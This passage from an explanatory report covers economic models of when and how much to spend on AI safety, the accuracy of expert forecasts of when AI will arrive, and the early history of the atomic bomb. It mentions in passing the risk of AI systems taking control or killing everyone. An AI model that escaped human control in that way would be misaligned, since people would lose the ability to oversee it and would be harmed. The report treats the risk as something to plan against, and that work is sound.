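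The estimates came from between five and eight colleagues, whose answers for the resource ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that switching from one person's numbers to another's could reverse the conclusion. The calculation still shows that a low probability of early arrival doesn't justify ignoring that possibility. The essay *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* offers a reason to give more weight to later arrival. If AGI comes later, its development will probably be slower and institutions will probably cope better with it. The future would then be worth more by default, so preventing AI systems from taking control of it would also be worth more.

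### What a whole country should pay

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, replaces the philanthropist with a typical American who cares only about people alive today. In each of the next T years, this person gives up a share s of income to reduce the risk of extinction. The risk comes only once, at the end of the T years. Without spending, the risk is δ₀, and spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it.

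Suppose spending one year's GDP would eliminate a fraction ξ of the removable risk. Spending a share s of GDP each year for T years adds up to sT years of GDP, which leaves (1 − ξ)^(sT) of the removable risk. This equals e^(−αs), where α = −T ln(1 − ξ), which is roughly ξT when ξ is small.

To find when the best share is zero, compare the cost and benefit of the first dollar. Let WTP, for willingness to pay, be the amount the person would give to remove all the removable risk, in years of income. With income set at 1, raising s slightly from zero costs s in lost consumption and removes a fraction αs of the removable risk, which is worth αs × WTP. The person should therefore spend nothing if α × WTP is below 1, or approximately if

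ξ × T × WTP < 1.

Jones's main example has a ten-year period and a 1% extinction risk, half of which spending could remove. US agencies value an average life at about $10 million. A 40-year-old with 40 years left to live would have about 30 left when the risk is realised, so Jones uses $7.5 million. After discounting, that is about 120 years of average consumption. Multiplying by 1% and then by a half gives a willingness to pay of 0.6 years of income. If a year's GDP would eliminate half the removable risk, the calculation is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above the threshold of 1 at which spending becomes worthwhile. The best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

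These inputs are guesses, so Jones ran 10 million simulations, with each input drawn evenly from a range:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove | 0–100% |
| Share of removable risk eliminated by a year's GDP | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk is realised | 5–20 |

The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs. It was zero in 33.1% of runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%, so a positive budget below 1% of GDP was best in under 2% of runs. With a maximum risk of 10% instead of 2%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the share of runs in which spending nothing was best fell to 12.8%.

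In the main example, the arrival date has a modest effect on the best share of GDP to spend on safety each year. That share is 16.9% if the risk is five years away, 15.8% if it is ten and 10.2% if it is twenty. Total spending over the whole period is about 0.8, 1.6 and 2.0 years of GDP, respectively, so an earlier arrival means spending more each year but less in total.

A short period can also make it best to spend nothing. Jones gives a best share of 7.2% for ten years if spending a year's GDP would eliminate only 20% of the removable risk, instead of 50%. Under the same assumption, solving his equation gives zero for five years and about 7.6% for twenty.

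| Years until the risk is realised | A year's GDP removes 50% of removable risk | A year's GDP removes 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.9% of GDP a year | 0 |
| 10 | 15.8% | 7.2% |
| 20 | 10.2% | about 7.6% |

With the weaker programme and only five years, even the first dollar removes too little risk to be worth spending. An official who hears that AGI is five years away might therefore reasonably spend a great deal or nothing, depending on how well the money would work, which nobody has measured. Jones's range also gives most of its weight to programmes that work quite well.

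Jones's model leaves out two practical limits that matter most when time is short. It has no lead time, so money spent in the final year counts as much as money spent in the first. It also has no penalty for spending quickly, though a small research field could hardly put a sixth of national income to good use next year. In Cook and Corlouer's model, diminishing returns to each year's spending are a central reason to start early.

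### The cost of slowing development

All of these models take the arrival date as given, but a government might try to change it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator and one AI company, which divides its computing capacity between research on more capable models, safety research and paying customers. At full speed, the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. The company goes from automating computer programming to outperforming top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of losing control of its AI along the way. These assumptions about speed and risk come from an example by the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*.

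The regulator wants more safety research and can take the capacity for it from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers does not change any arrival date. Taking it from capability research slows development, but halving that research's share of capacity delays completion by only about four months, partly because total capacity doubles every six months.

Slowing down gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to existing dangerous models. In Gan's main case, the extra time matters more. Moving a unit of capacity to safety research reduces the danger by 25% more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers. If safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, taking the unit from customers reduces the danger more.

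Delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the capacity that the company can release once capability research is finished. If customers could use all of that capacity at once, they would lose about 1.7 times as much when a unit is taken from capability research as when it is taken from them directly, so the regulator should leave capability research alone. If they could use none of it, they would lose slightly less when the unit is taken from research, so the regulator should take some capacity from both.

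Gan estimates that reducing service to customers to make room for safety work, most of it early, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without slowing research. Customers would lose the equivalent of about two months of average service. The best rule that also slowed research lowered the risk by less than one further percentage point. But Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause at the start would lower the risk to 40%, and the 51% depends on that judgement. The case for working early also depends on Gan's assumption that the danger ends when development does, which leaves less risk for later safety knowledge to reduce.

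Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues against long delays because people die while they wait. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. Bostrom counts only the interests of people already alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and most disease, their life expectancy might rise to 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then lengthen the average life as long as

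(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any risk below about 97%. This depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting can still be worthwhile if it makes the launch safer. On Bostrom's figures, about 2.5% of people die each year before the launch. If the launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk by at least about two percentage points. In most of Bostrom's cases, the best delay is a few years at most. The best delay is short both when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon falls, and when it is very slow, because waiting barely lowers the risk.

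Bostrom often finds it best to develop the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full use, because he assumes, without data, that safety work speeds up greatly once researchers can study the finished system. If he is right, a funder should keep a large reserve for the final period. In their original model, Cook and Corlouer guess, also without data, that last-minute research money buys almost nothing, which would mean that most of the useful spending has to come earlier.

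Bostrom notes earlier work showing that if we give weight to future generations, very long delays can be best when they reduce the risk of extinction. Among people alive today, the old and the ill have more reason to want an early launch than the young and healthy. Bostrom also considers a decision maker who tests the system during the pause. The best plan is then to launch soon if the tests go well and keep waiting if they don't, a choice that a fixed launch date would rule out.

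### Ministries and competing firms

Almost all of these decision makers are philanthropists with a shared fund, or planners who act for everyone and can carry out whatever they decide. A ministry usually gets its budget a year at a time and can't invest what it doesn't spend, so the percentages of capital in Cook and Corlouer's and Dickens's models don't apply to it, and neither does much of their argument for saving. Like Dickens's donors, a ministry would have other uses for money after AGI arrives, but it also has them now.

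Jones's calculation fits a national government better, because it counts only the government's own citizens and uses the values that US agencies already apply. But the calculation is for a country the size of the United States. A country a tenth as large, with the same risk per person, could buy only a tenth as much protection with the same share of its income. The product in the main example would fall from 3 to 0.3, so the country should spend nothing on its own, although ten such countries acting together should spend heavily.

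A competing firm has even less reason to follow the planner's schedule. If it counted only 1% of the harm as its own loss, the product would be 0.03. It might still pay for safety work that helps sales, but that spending would depend more on its customers than on the date of AGI. Jones observes that AI companies' decisions affect many people outside the companies, and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient.

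Some results depend less on who is deciding. A ministry that expects AGI sooner should generally start sooner, provided its programme can take effect in time. It should respond mainly to large changes in the timeline. If few others are preparing for early arrival, it should also give that possibility more weight than its probability alone would justify. Ord's advice to begin with training, flexible skills and a check on the direction of the work suits a ministry at least as well as a donor.

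A shorter timeline may not lead a firm in a race to spend more on safety, because a firm that thinks AGI is near may put more into reaching it first. In Gan's model, the regulator allows no stage of development to fall more than 12 months behind, to stop a rival from overtaking, but the rival never reacts to what the company does. The regulator can also see how the company divides its computing capacity between safety and capability research, and can enforce that split. In practice, as Gan acknowledges, outsiders would struggle to tell the two kinds of research apart, and some safety research makes models more capable.

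## How well experts have estimated arrival dates

The spending schedules by Cook and Corlouer, by Dickens and by Jones all depend on an arrival date or timeline estimated by someone else. For advanced AI, many of these estimates come from surveys of researchers, forecasting contests and websites that collect predictions. Most of the forecasts are for dates still in the future, so nobody can yet say how accurate they are, but enough shorter-term forecasts have come due to give some idea.

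### Four surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round. The researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI research venues in 2022. They offered a $50 reward and described the topic only vaguely, so that people with strong views would not be much more likely to reply. About 18,500 invitations arrived, and 2,778 people (15%) answered.

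The main question was about high-level machine intelligence, which exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace and colleagues told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The average curve gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

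They also asked about the "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Responses | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence | Even odds of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | more than 60 years later |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 analysed | 2042 | 2098 |

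Experts' estimated arrival date for high-level machine intelligence barely changed in the first six years of surveys. The second round ran from June to August 2022 (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022), a few months before the release of ChatGPT. The estimate moved 18 years earlier over the next two rounds.

Grace's team collected the latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, the team sent 19,874 invitations and about 10% replied. The sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where the team finds its respondents. The 2042 estimate therefore reflects the views of academics more than those of industry researchers, and those views were nearly two years old when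 they were published.

Neither a change in who was invited nor differences in who replied seems likely to explain the big jump in 2023. Grace had invited authors from only two venues in earlier rounds, but the 2023 respondents from those venues gave much the same answers as the rest. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace writes that people whose first degree was from Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. That group expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others did, so a fuller response might have made the forecast date slightly earlier.

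The distant dates look more doubtful when compared with the dates for narrower tasks. The 2022 and 2023 rounds also covered 32 of these tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. On average, their dates moved only one year earlier between the two rounds, and 11 of them moved later. Over the same period, the date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Respondents may have had good reason to revise their view of general ability more than their view of specific tasks. Still, an estimate that can fall by 48 years in one year has very little basis.

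Estimates for near and distant milestones have moved in opposite directions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a late-2019 survey that included some people who had also been surveyed in 2016. Their date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, although the group was small and the change was not statistically significant. The same people gave earlier dates than before for several nearer milestones.

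### How the wording changes the date

Grace and colleagues asked each timing question in two forms. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability that the event would happen within fixed periods, which were 10, 20 and 40 years for high-level machine intelligence. Someone with a settled view of the timeline would give consistent answers in either form. But in 2023, the combined answers reached a 50% probability after 17 years among respondents given the first form and after 34 years among those given the second. The published date of 2047 gives the two forms equal weight, and nobody knows which is more accurate.

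*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that the raw survey answers depend on how the question is asked. When respondents were asked for the year by which the chance of arrival would be 50%, the median answer was 20 years away. When they were asked for the chance of arrival within 20 years, the median answer was 30%, and it reached 50% only for the 40-year period. An official who asks for the chance of arrival by a given deadline will therefore tend to get an answer that implies later arrival than one who asks for a date.

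Asking about occupations instead of tasks makes an even bigger difference. In 2023 respondents expected full automation of occupations 69 years after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and in the 2024 round the gap was still 56 years. The two should come at about the same time, because machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ. Before answering about full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious. Some may also have imagined employers replacing people, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

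Adamczewski found that other writers have reported the task result far more often than the occupation result. Many readers will therefore have seen the 2047 estimate without learning that researchers who were asked a very similar question in the same survey gave 2116.

The method of averaging also matters, especially for the early years. Suppose three experts out of ten give a 60% chance of arrival by some deadline and the other seven give 1%. The mean is 18.7%, while the median is 1% and barely reflects the three higher estimates. If an official thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct figure, because the three worried experts may be the ones who understand the technology.

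Grace and colleagues use the mean, which on the task question gives a 20% chance by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. Adamczewski combined the task and occupation questions, took the median and got 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is an improvement and chose it for convenience. Still, the comparison shows that an analyst can move the 20% date by 17 years without collecting new answers. Both averages hide wide disagreement. In Adamczewski's analysis, the middle half of respondents gave chances of full automation by 2048 that ranged from 1% to 60%.

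A question can also measure something other than what readers assume. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of AI experts who answer questions repeatedly over several years. The panel's organisers first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. After a critic objected, they corrected the wording, because the experts had estimated what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that events most resembled the rapid scenario. An expert who thought rapid progress impossible could still answer 23% if they expected 23% of the panel to misjudge what had happened.

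### Predictions of human-level AI since the 1950s

Individual scientists and writers were predicting dates long before these surveys. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave or implied a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. The date was most often 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts contradicted one another considerably and did no better than non-experts. They also tested a popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths, and found no support for it.

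AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) warns of errors in the analysis that put the conclusion about experts and non-experts in doubt. The disagreement among experts is harder to dismiss. If forecasts made at the same time differ by a century, most of them must be wrong by decades, although their average might still be informative.

Some early forecasts were plainly too soon. In a talk on this research, Armstrong said that the scientists who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 expected to come close to general AI in a few months of work. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, wrote in 1978 that hardware equal to a human brain would be cheap within ten years, and that thinking machines would begin to appear then if software kept pace. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes his forecast and one from 1985 by Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the field. Solomonoff expected a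 general theory of intelligence to take one to fifty years, and a machine that used it to take another ten or fifteen. His arrival dates therefore range from 1996 to 2050, which makes the forecast hard to prove wrong and of little use to anyone setting a budget.

Pessimists have made mistakes too. Nine years after Dartmouth, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was claiming that AI had almost reached its limit.

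Until human-level AI exists, a forecast of its arrival can be proved wrong only by being too early. A forecast of 1988 has already failed, but if human-level AI arrives in 2035, nobody can count a forecast of 2090 as an error until then. Any list of failed forecasts compiled before the technology exists will therefore lean towards optimism, even if forecasters as a group do not, so these cases do not show that experts usually predict AI too early.

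Published predictions also come disproportionately from optimists, who are more likely to enter a field, and editors prefer exciting dates to dull ones. AI Impacts guesses that the optimism of people in the field brings median estimates forward by about two decades, and that editors' preferences do so by less than one decade. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed several groups, whose respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. But *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of the 170 respondents to that survey had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, while only 29 were among the hundred most cited authors in AI. The conference groups gave the earliest dates.

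A survey that reaches less enthusiastic researchers can produce very different estimates. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a survey that Donald Michie published in 1973, when bold public predictions were common. Most of his respondents thought that something like human-level intelligence would take 50 years or more, an estimate few people would now call too early.

### Forecasts that have come due

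Nearer milestones are a better test of expert estimates than the survey date of 2042, which nobody can check yet. Even the 10% chance by 2027 will not be proved wrong if the technology hasn't arrived by then. Levermore (2023) checked 32 nearer milestones from the 2016 survey, six and a half years after the researchers had answered. He estimated that their probabilities implied about nine of the tasks would be feasible by then, and he judged that ten were.

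Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. The experts scored 0.21, while someone who always says 50% would score 0.25. Stretching or shrinking all their dates by a factor of 1.5 made the score worse, so the estimates in this set were not clearly too early or too late overall.

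The experts were nearly right about how many of the 32 tasks AI would master, but only slightly better than a uniform guess at predicting which ones. A forecaster who gave every task the same 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored about 0.22. Levermore put the experts at a disadvantage by rounding their probabilities down to the nearest figure they had given. He also had to make some subjective judgments about what counted as feasible.

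AI progressed faster than the experts expected in language and coding, and slower in robotics and games. The experts had put even odds on AI writing good simple Python code within ten years, and the same odds on it answering open-ended questions well in that time. Levermore judged both feasible by early 2023. The experts had also expected machines to fold laundry as well as people in five and a half years and to win the computer game Angry Birds in four, but he counted neither as done.

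Forecasters in contests on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, have made larger errors, usually by expecting progress too late. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, organised a contest in which skilled forecasters predicted the best scores AI systems would reach in later years. For June 2022 they expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best system scored 50.3%, about what they had expected for 2025. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% and the best system scored 67.5%. They slightly overestimated progress on one test, which measured whether image recognition could withstand deliberate tampering.

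In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, subject experts and "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests, estimated when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level scores. A single surprise proves little, since events with an 8.6% chance should happen about one time in twelve. Together with Steinhardt's results, though, it suggests that people who are good at forecasting elections or wars can predict AI advances much too late.

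More recently, panellists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) predicted how AI would do on software tasks that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ranks by how long they take a skilled person. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest tasks that any AI system could complete 80% of the time took people an hour and a half. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030. The results aren't in yet, but these forecasts oddly imply that growth will be much slower after 2026.

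These two answers imply very different growth rates. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months means doubling roughly every seven months, while going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 means doubling only every two and a half to three years. It looks as if many respondents followed the trend for the near date and relied on a general feeling that eight hours was far off for the later one. However, some experts may have had a reason to expect such a slowdown, and the medians of two questions need not describe any one person's view. The superforecasters expected 3.5 hours by the end of the year and eight hours by 2028, which implies a milder slowdown. METR added a new Anthropic model to its results on May 8, while the survey was still open, so some panellists had newer information than others.

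Metaculus, an online platform that combines predictions from thousands of users, reviewed its own record on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI and 88 questions about numbers or dates. Both the users' combined forecast and the site's own weighted version beat simple baselines. However, Metaculus has an interest in the result, and resolved questions are mostly short-term. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) assesses his own record more frankly, reporting a Brier score of 0.22. He did best where he could extrapolate from numbers and worst where he had relied on a few enthusiastic experts or a sense that a subject was fashionable.

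### The costs of solar panels and other energy technologies

Brundage's remark about extrapolation is consistent with evidence from energy, where there are many more past forecasts to check. Meng and colleagues (2021) compared expert forecasts of the cost of six energy technologies with forecasts that extended past trends. The trend forecasts assumed that costs fall steadily over time or by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The researchers checked forecasts made from various starting years against actual costs in 2019.

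The trend models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central estimates were also closer to it. Both methods still underestimated progress for almost every technology. Meng and colleagues attribute this partly to policies and market changes that sped up the whole sector, which neither the experts' forecasts nor the past trends reflected.

Energy should be easier to forecast than AI. Engineers already knew how to make a solar panel, and anyone can look up what one costs, but there is no agreed scale for measuring progress towards high-level machine intelligence. The energy record is most comparable to forecasts of benchmark scores, which improve year by year and which people have tended to underestimate. It is a much weaker guide to when a technology that does not yet exist will first work.

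### Estimates in 2026

Current forecasts for advanced AI differ by decades, partly because they describe different events.

| Forecast | Event | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, March 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | about 2030 |
| Metaculus users, 2025 | "Weak" and "strong" general AI, judged by set tests | about 2030 |
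| Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, October 2026 | AI that matches a well-trained person across many intellectual tasks | 2029 to 2031 |
| Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| Survey of AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| The same survey | Machines that can do every occupation | 2098 |

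Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus users' estimates for the arrival of general AI have fallen from 50 years away to about five, and that some leaders of AI companies expect it within one to four years. They also find that people disagree even when they use the same definition and look at the same data, including colleagues with similar training.

The Cybernews poll shows how loosely people use the term "AGI". Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of the researchers said AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Yet 52.4% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought superintelligence would require one. The poll is weak evidence about the profession as a whole, because it covered a small group and having contributed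 to an unreviewed paper was enough to qualify.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, forecasts separately when AI will be able to do jobs and when it will be doing them. He gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge work exists by 2027 and a 75% chance by 2045. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of such jobs within ten years of that point. A labour ministry should therefore use his forecast of adoption, while a ministry worried about weapons should use his forecast of ability.

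Neither experts nor superforecasters always expect faster progress. Superforecasters named an earlier date than experts for METR's software tasks. But in a pilot study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts gave a 20% chance that six years of AI progress could be compressed into two in the next few years, while superforecasters gave 8%. An official therefore cannot correct for bias just by knowing which group made a forecast.

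### Using such numbers in a budget

The wording of a survey question can determine whether the official acts, because the decision depends more on the chance of early arrival than on the median. In the earlier example with a six-year lead time and early work that fails half the time, the official should act if the chance of arrival in year 8 is above about 17%. In the 2023 survey, the averaged answers about tasks gave a 20% chance of arrival by 2031, eight years later, which favours acting. The answers about occupations did not reach 10% until 2037, which favours waiting.

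The official needs to decide which event would cause the harm before looking up any date. That event will often be narrower than high-level machine intelligence. For example, a model could help design a pathogen without outperforming people at every task. Experts may also be able to say more about one such ability than about all of them at once. The official should ask them for both a date and a probability of arrival by a fixed year. If the two answers would lead to different budgets, the experts' timeline is too vague to settle the budget, and the official should look harder at the cost and likely value of the protection.

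Small revisions to expert estimates deserve little attention. The estimate moved five years between the last two surveys, from 2047 to 2042, while two ways of asking the same question in 2023 produced answers 17 years apart. In Cook's model, too, small changes in a timeline were worth almost nothing to the funder.

Forecasts of specific software abilities a few years ahead are more useful, provided the official allows for their tendency to put arrival too late. The forecasters in Steinhardt's contest were off by about three years on the MATH benchmark, an error that would use up half of a six-year lead time. For robots and other physical systems, the record gives less reason to expect arrival earlier than forecast, so the official can reasonably leave a smaller margin.

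Asking forecasters what would change their minds also helps. Forecasters in the pilot study put the chance of six years of progress happening in two at 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Sarma and colleagues recommend reviewing plans when such observable events occur, for example when an AI system completes several weeks of software engineering unaided. The official can then agree in advance what to fund when the event occurs, although this works only for measures that can be ready within the warning time the event provides.

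## The atomic bomb, 1933 to 1949

Government papers on the atomic bomb often show both what experts expected and what officials did about it, whereas the surveys and contests on AI rarely show what officials did. Nearly all the money went into building the weapon, and that is weapons spending even where its makers described it as protection against an enemy's bomb. The far smaller safety investment went into secrecy, monitoring of uranium supplies, instruments for measuring radiation, a plan for international control and a system for detecting foreign tests.

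### Rutherford and "moonshine"

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He was referring to recent work by John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who had fired protons at lithium in his laboratory and split some of its nuclei. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, give the figures from one of his later lectures. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, but only one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus. If each proton carried a million electron volts, the experimenters got back about a six-millionth of the energy they put in, so Rutherford was right that nobody could run a power station this way.

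Newspapers reported Rutherford's claim differently. In the American version that Badash and colleagues quote, he spoke only of what was possible "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". The London *Times* left out that condition, according to *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, though it did report that he called the process poor and inefficient. In *Splitting the Atom* (1933), the Ashburton Guardian, a New Zealand newspaper, printed a one-sentence cable stating that experiments had proved the hope of releasing atomic energy to be moonshine, which extended his judgement about one method to the whole idea.

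Other experts' forecasts were no better. Niels Bohr remarked in 1936 that the goal seemed more remote the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions. A US government report of January 1939 classed atomic energy as possible but "unattainable practically". By then Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin had already found that uranium nuclei split when neutrons strike them, which physicists soon called fission. Badash and colleagues explain that scientists had judged the prospects by imagining improvements to known processes, and none had expected a nucleus to break into large pieces. An official who consulted them would have learned what existing methods could do, but almost nothing about when atomic energy would arrive.

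Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin that year, was bothered by Rutherford's remark. He went to Rutherford with a scheme for a two-stage reaction and later told a friend he had been "thrown out" of the office. Then, while walking in London, he thought of a *chain reaction*. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, every reaction could set off two more, and nobody would need to aim protons at nuclei. He did not know of such an element, and wrongly thought beryllium might be one.

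From the spring of 1934 Szilard applied for British patents on the idea and tried to get the government to keep it secret. The War Office saw no need, but the Admiralty accepted the patent. This safety investment cost almost nothing, and Szilard made it because a bomb seemed possible, without any estimate of when it might arrive. It achieved little, since Hahn and Strassmann found fission without his help. Szilard had nearly given up by then, and on 21 December 1938 he asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. On 26 January 1939, after hearing the news from Berlin, he cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

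### The conversation with Hankey

Rutherford may have been less certain than he sounded. Around 1930, at a Royal Society social event, he approached Maurice Hankey, secretary of the committee that coordinated British defence planning, and suggested that nuclear experiments might someday matter to the country's defence. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford was privately advising Hankey to keep watch on the subject. *Advent calendar #23* quotes Jenkin attributing Rutherford's public dismissals to "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a devastating weapon.

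The evidence for the conversation is thin. Badash and colleagues take it from a book that Ronald Clark published in 1961, about thirty years after the event. Clark told Badash in 1971 that he had asked Hankey, who confirmed the account. Hankey was a direct witness, but Rutherford had died in 1937 and could not be asked, and Badash and colleagues cite no note from the time. After Hiroshima, Hankey could easily have remembered a casual remark as a warning. Badash and colleagues find it hard to say whether Rutherford was making idle conversation or voicing an intuition, although Hankey believed the latter.

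There is even less support for a deliberate policy of concealment. In a private letter of 1922, where he had no public to mislead, Rutherford told a friend that if atomic disintegration were feasible it would have happened long ago, and that he slept soundly. He also complained privately about Szilard's scheme to the first person he met in the corridor. In January 1936 he told a public audience that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities" if somebody could produce them cheaply, which someone hiding the danger would be unlikely to announce. He more likely thought useful atomic energy improbable but worth mentioning to someone responsible for defence. Badash and colleagues report no spending that followed from the conversation, so even on Jenkin's reading the private estimate had no visible effect on a budget.

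### Precautions in 1939

Experiments in Paris and New York in the spring of 1939 showed that a uranium nucleus gives off two or three neutrons when it splits. This made a chain reaction look possible, but a bomb still seemed remote. Bohr had worked out that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, an isotope that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. In April he said that making a bomb would take "the entire efforts of a country".

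Szilard tried secrecy again, this time by persuading Enrico Fermi and several other physicists in the United States to hold back their results on neutrons. Secrecy needed no funding and could start at once, but it required every laboratory to take part, and Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway. Its paper of 22 April 1939 prompted action in Germany and Britain within a week. German physicists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office, and by the summer the German army had its own office for nuclear research. In Britain, the physicists George Thomson and Lawrence Bragg alerted the government, and on 26 April the minister for the coordination of defence asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain all the Belgian uranium they could.

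Thomson and Bragg thought there was an even chance of a power source and a far smaller chance of an explosive, but they wanted the government to act because the possible harm was so great. The precaution was also cheap. The president of the Belgian mining company had only small stocks to sell, but he agreed to tell Britain about any unusual interest in uranium, which gave the government some chance of hearing about a foreign programme.

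Interest faded after war broke out in September. Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, thought a bomb could not be made. In the United States, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had drafted. It warned of bombs that might destroy a port but might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry, and it asked for a liaison between the government and the physicists rather than for government money. Roosevelt set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards. By early 1940 the armed services had provided $6,000.

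### A few kilograms instead of tons

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, made the estimate that changed policy. In the autumn of 1939 Peierls had published a theory of *critical mass*, the smallest amount of material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, he included no numbers because physicists knew the necessary quantities only roughly. Around February 1940 Frisch asked him what would happen with a large sample of pure uranium-235.

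The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* assumed that almost every collision between a neutron and a uranium-235 nucleus would cause fission, and that each fission would release 2.3 neutrons. Frisch and Peierls calculated that a neutron would travel 2.6 centimetres on average before hitting a nucleus. If the sphere of uranium is too small, neutrons escape through the surface faster than fission produces them. They found that the two rates balance at a radius of 0.8 times that average distance, or 2.1 centimetres. A sphere of that size weighs about 600 grams, and they suggested using about one kilogram for a bomb.

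| Estimate or weapon | Uranium-235 needed |
|---|---|
| Common view before 1940 | tons |
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | 600 grams to reach critical mass, about 1 kilogram for a bomb |
| MAUD Committee, 1941 | about 11 kilograms for a bomb |
| Hiroshima bomb, August 1945 | about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium |

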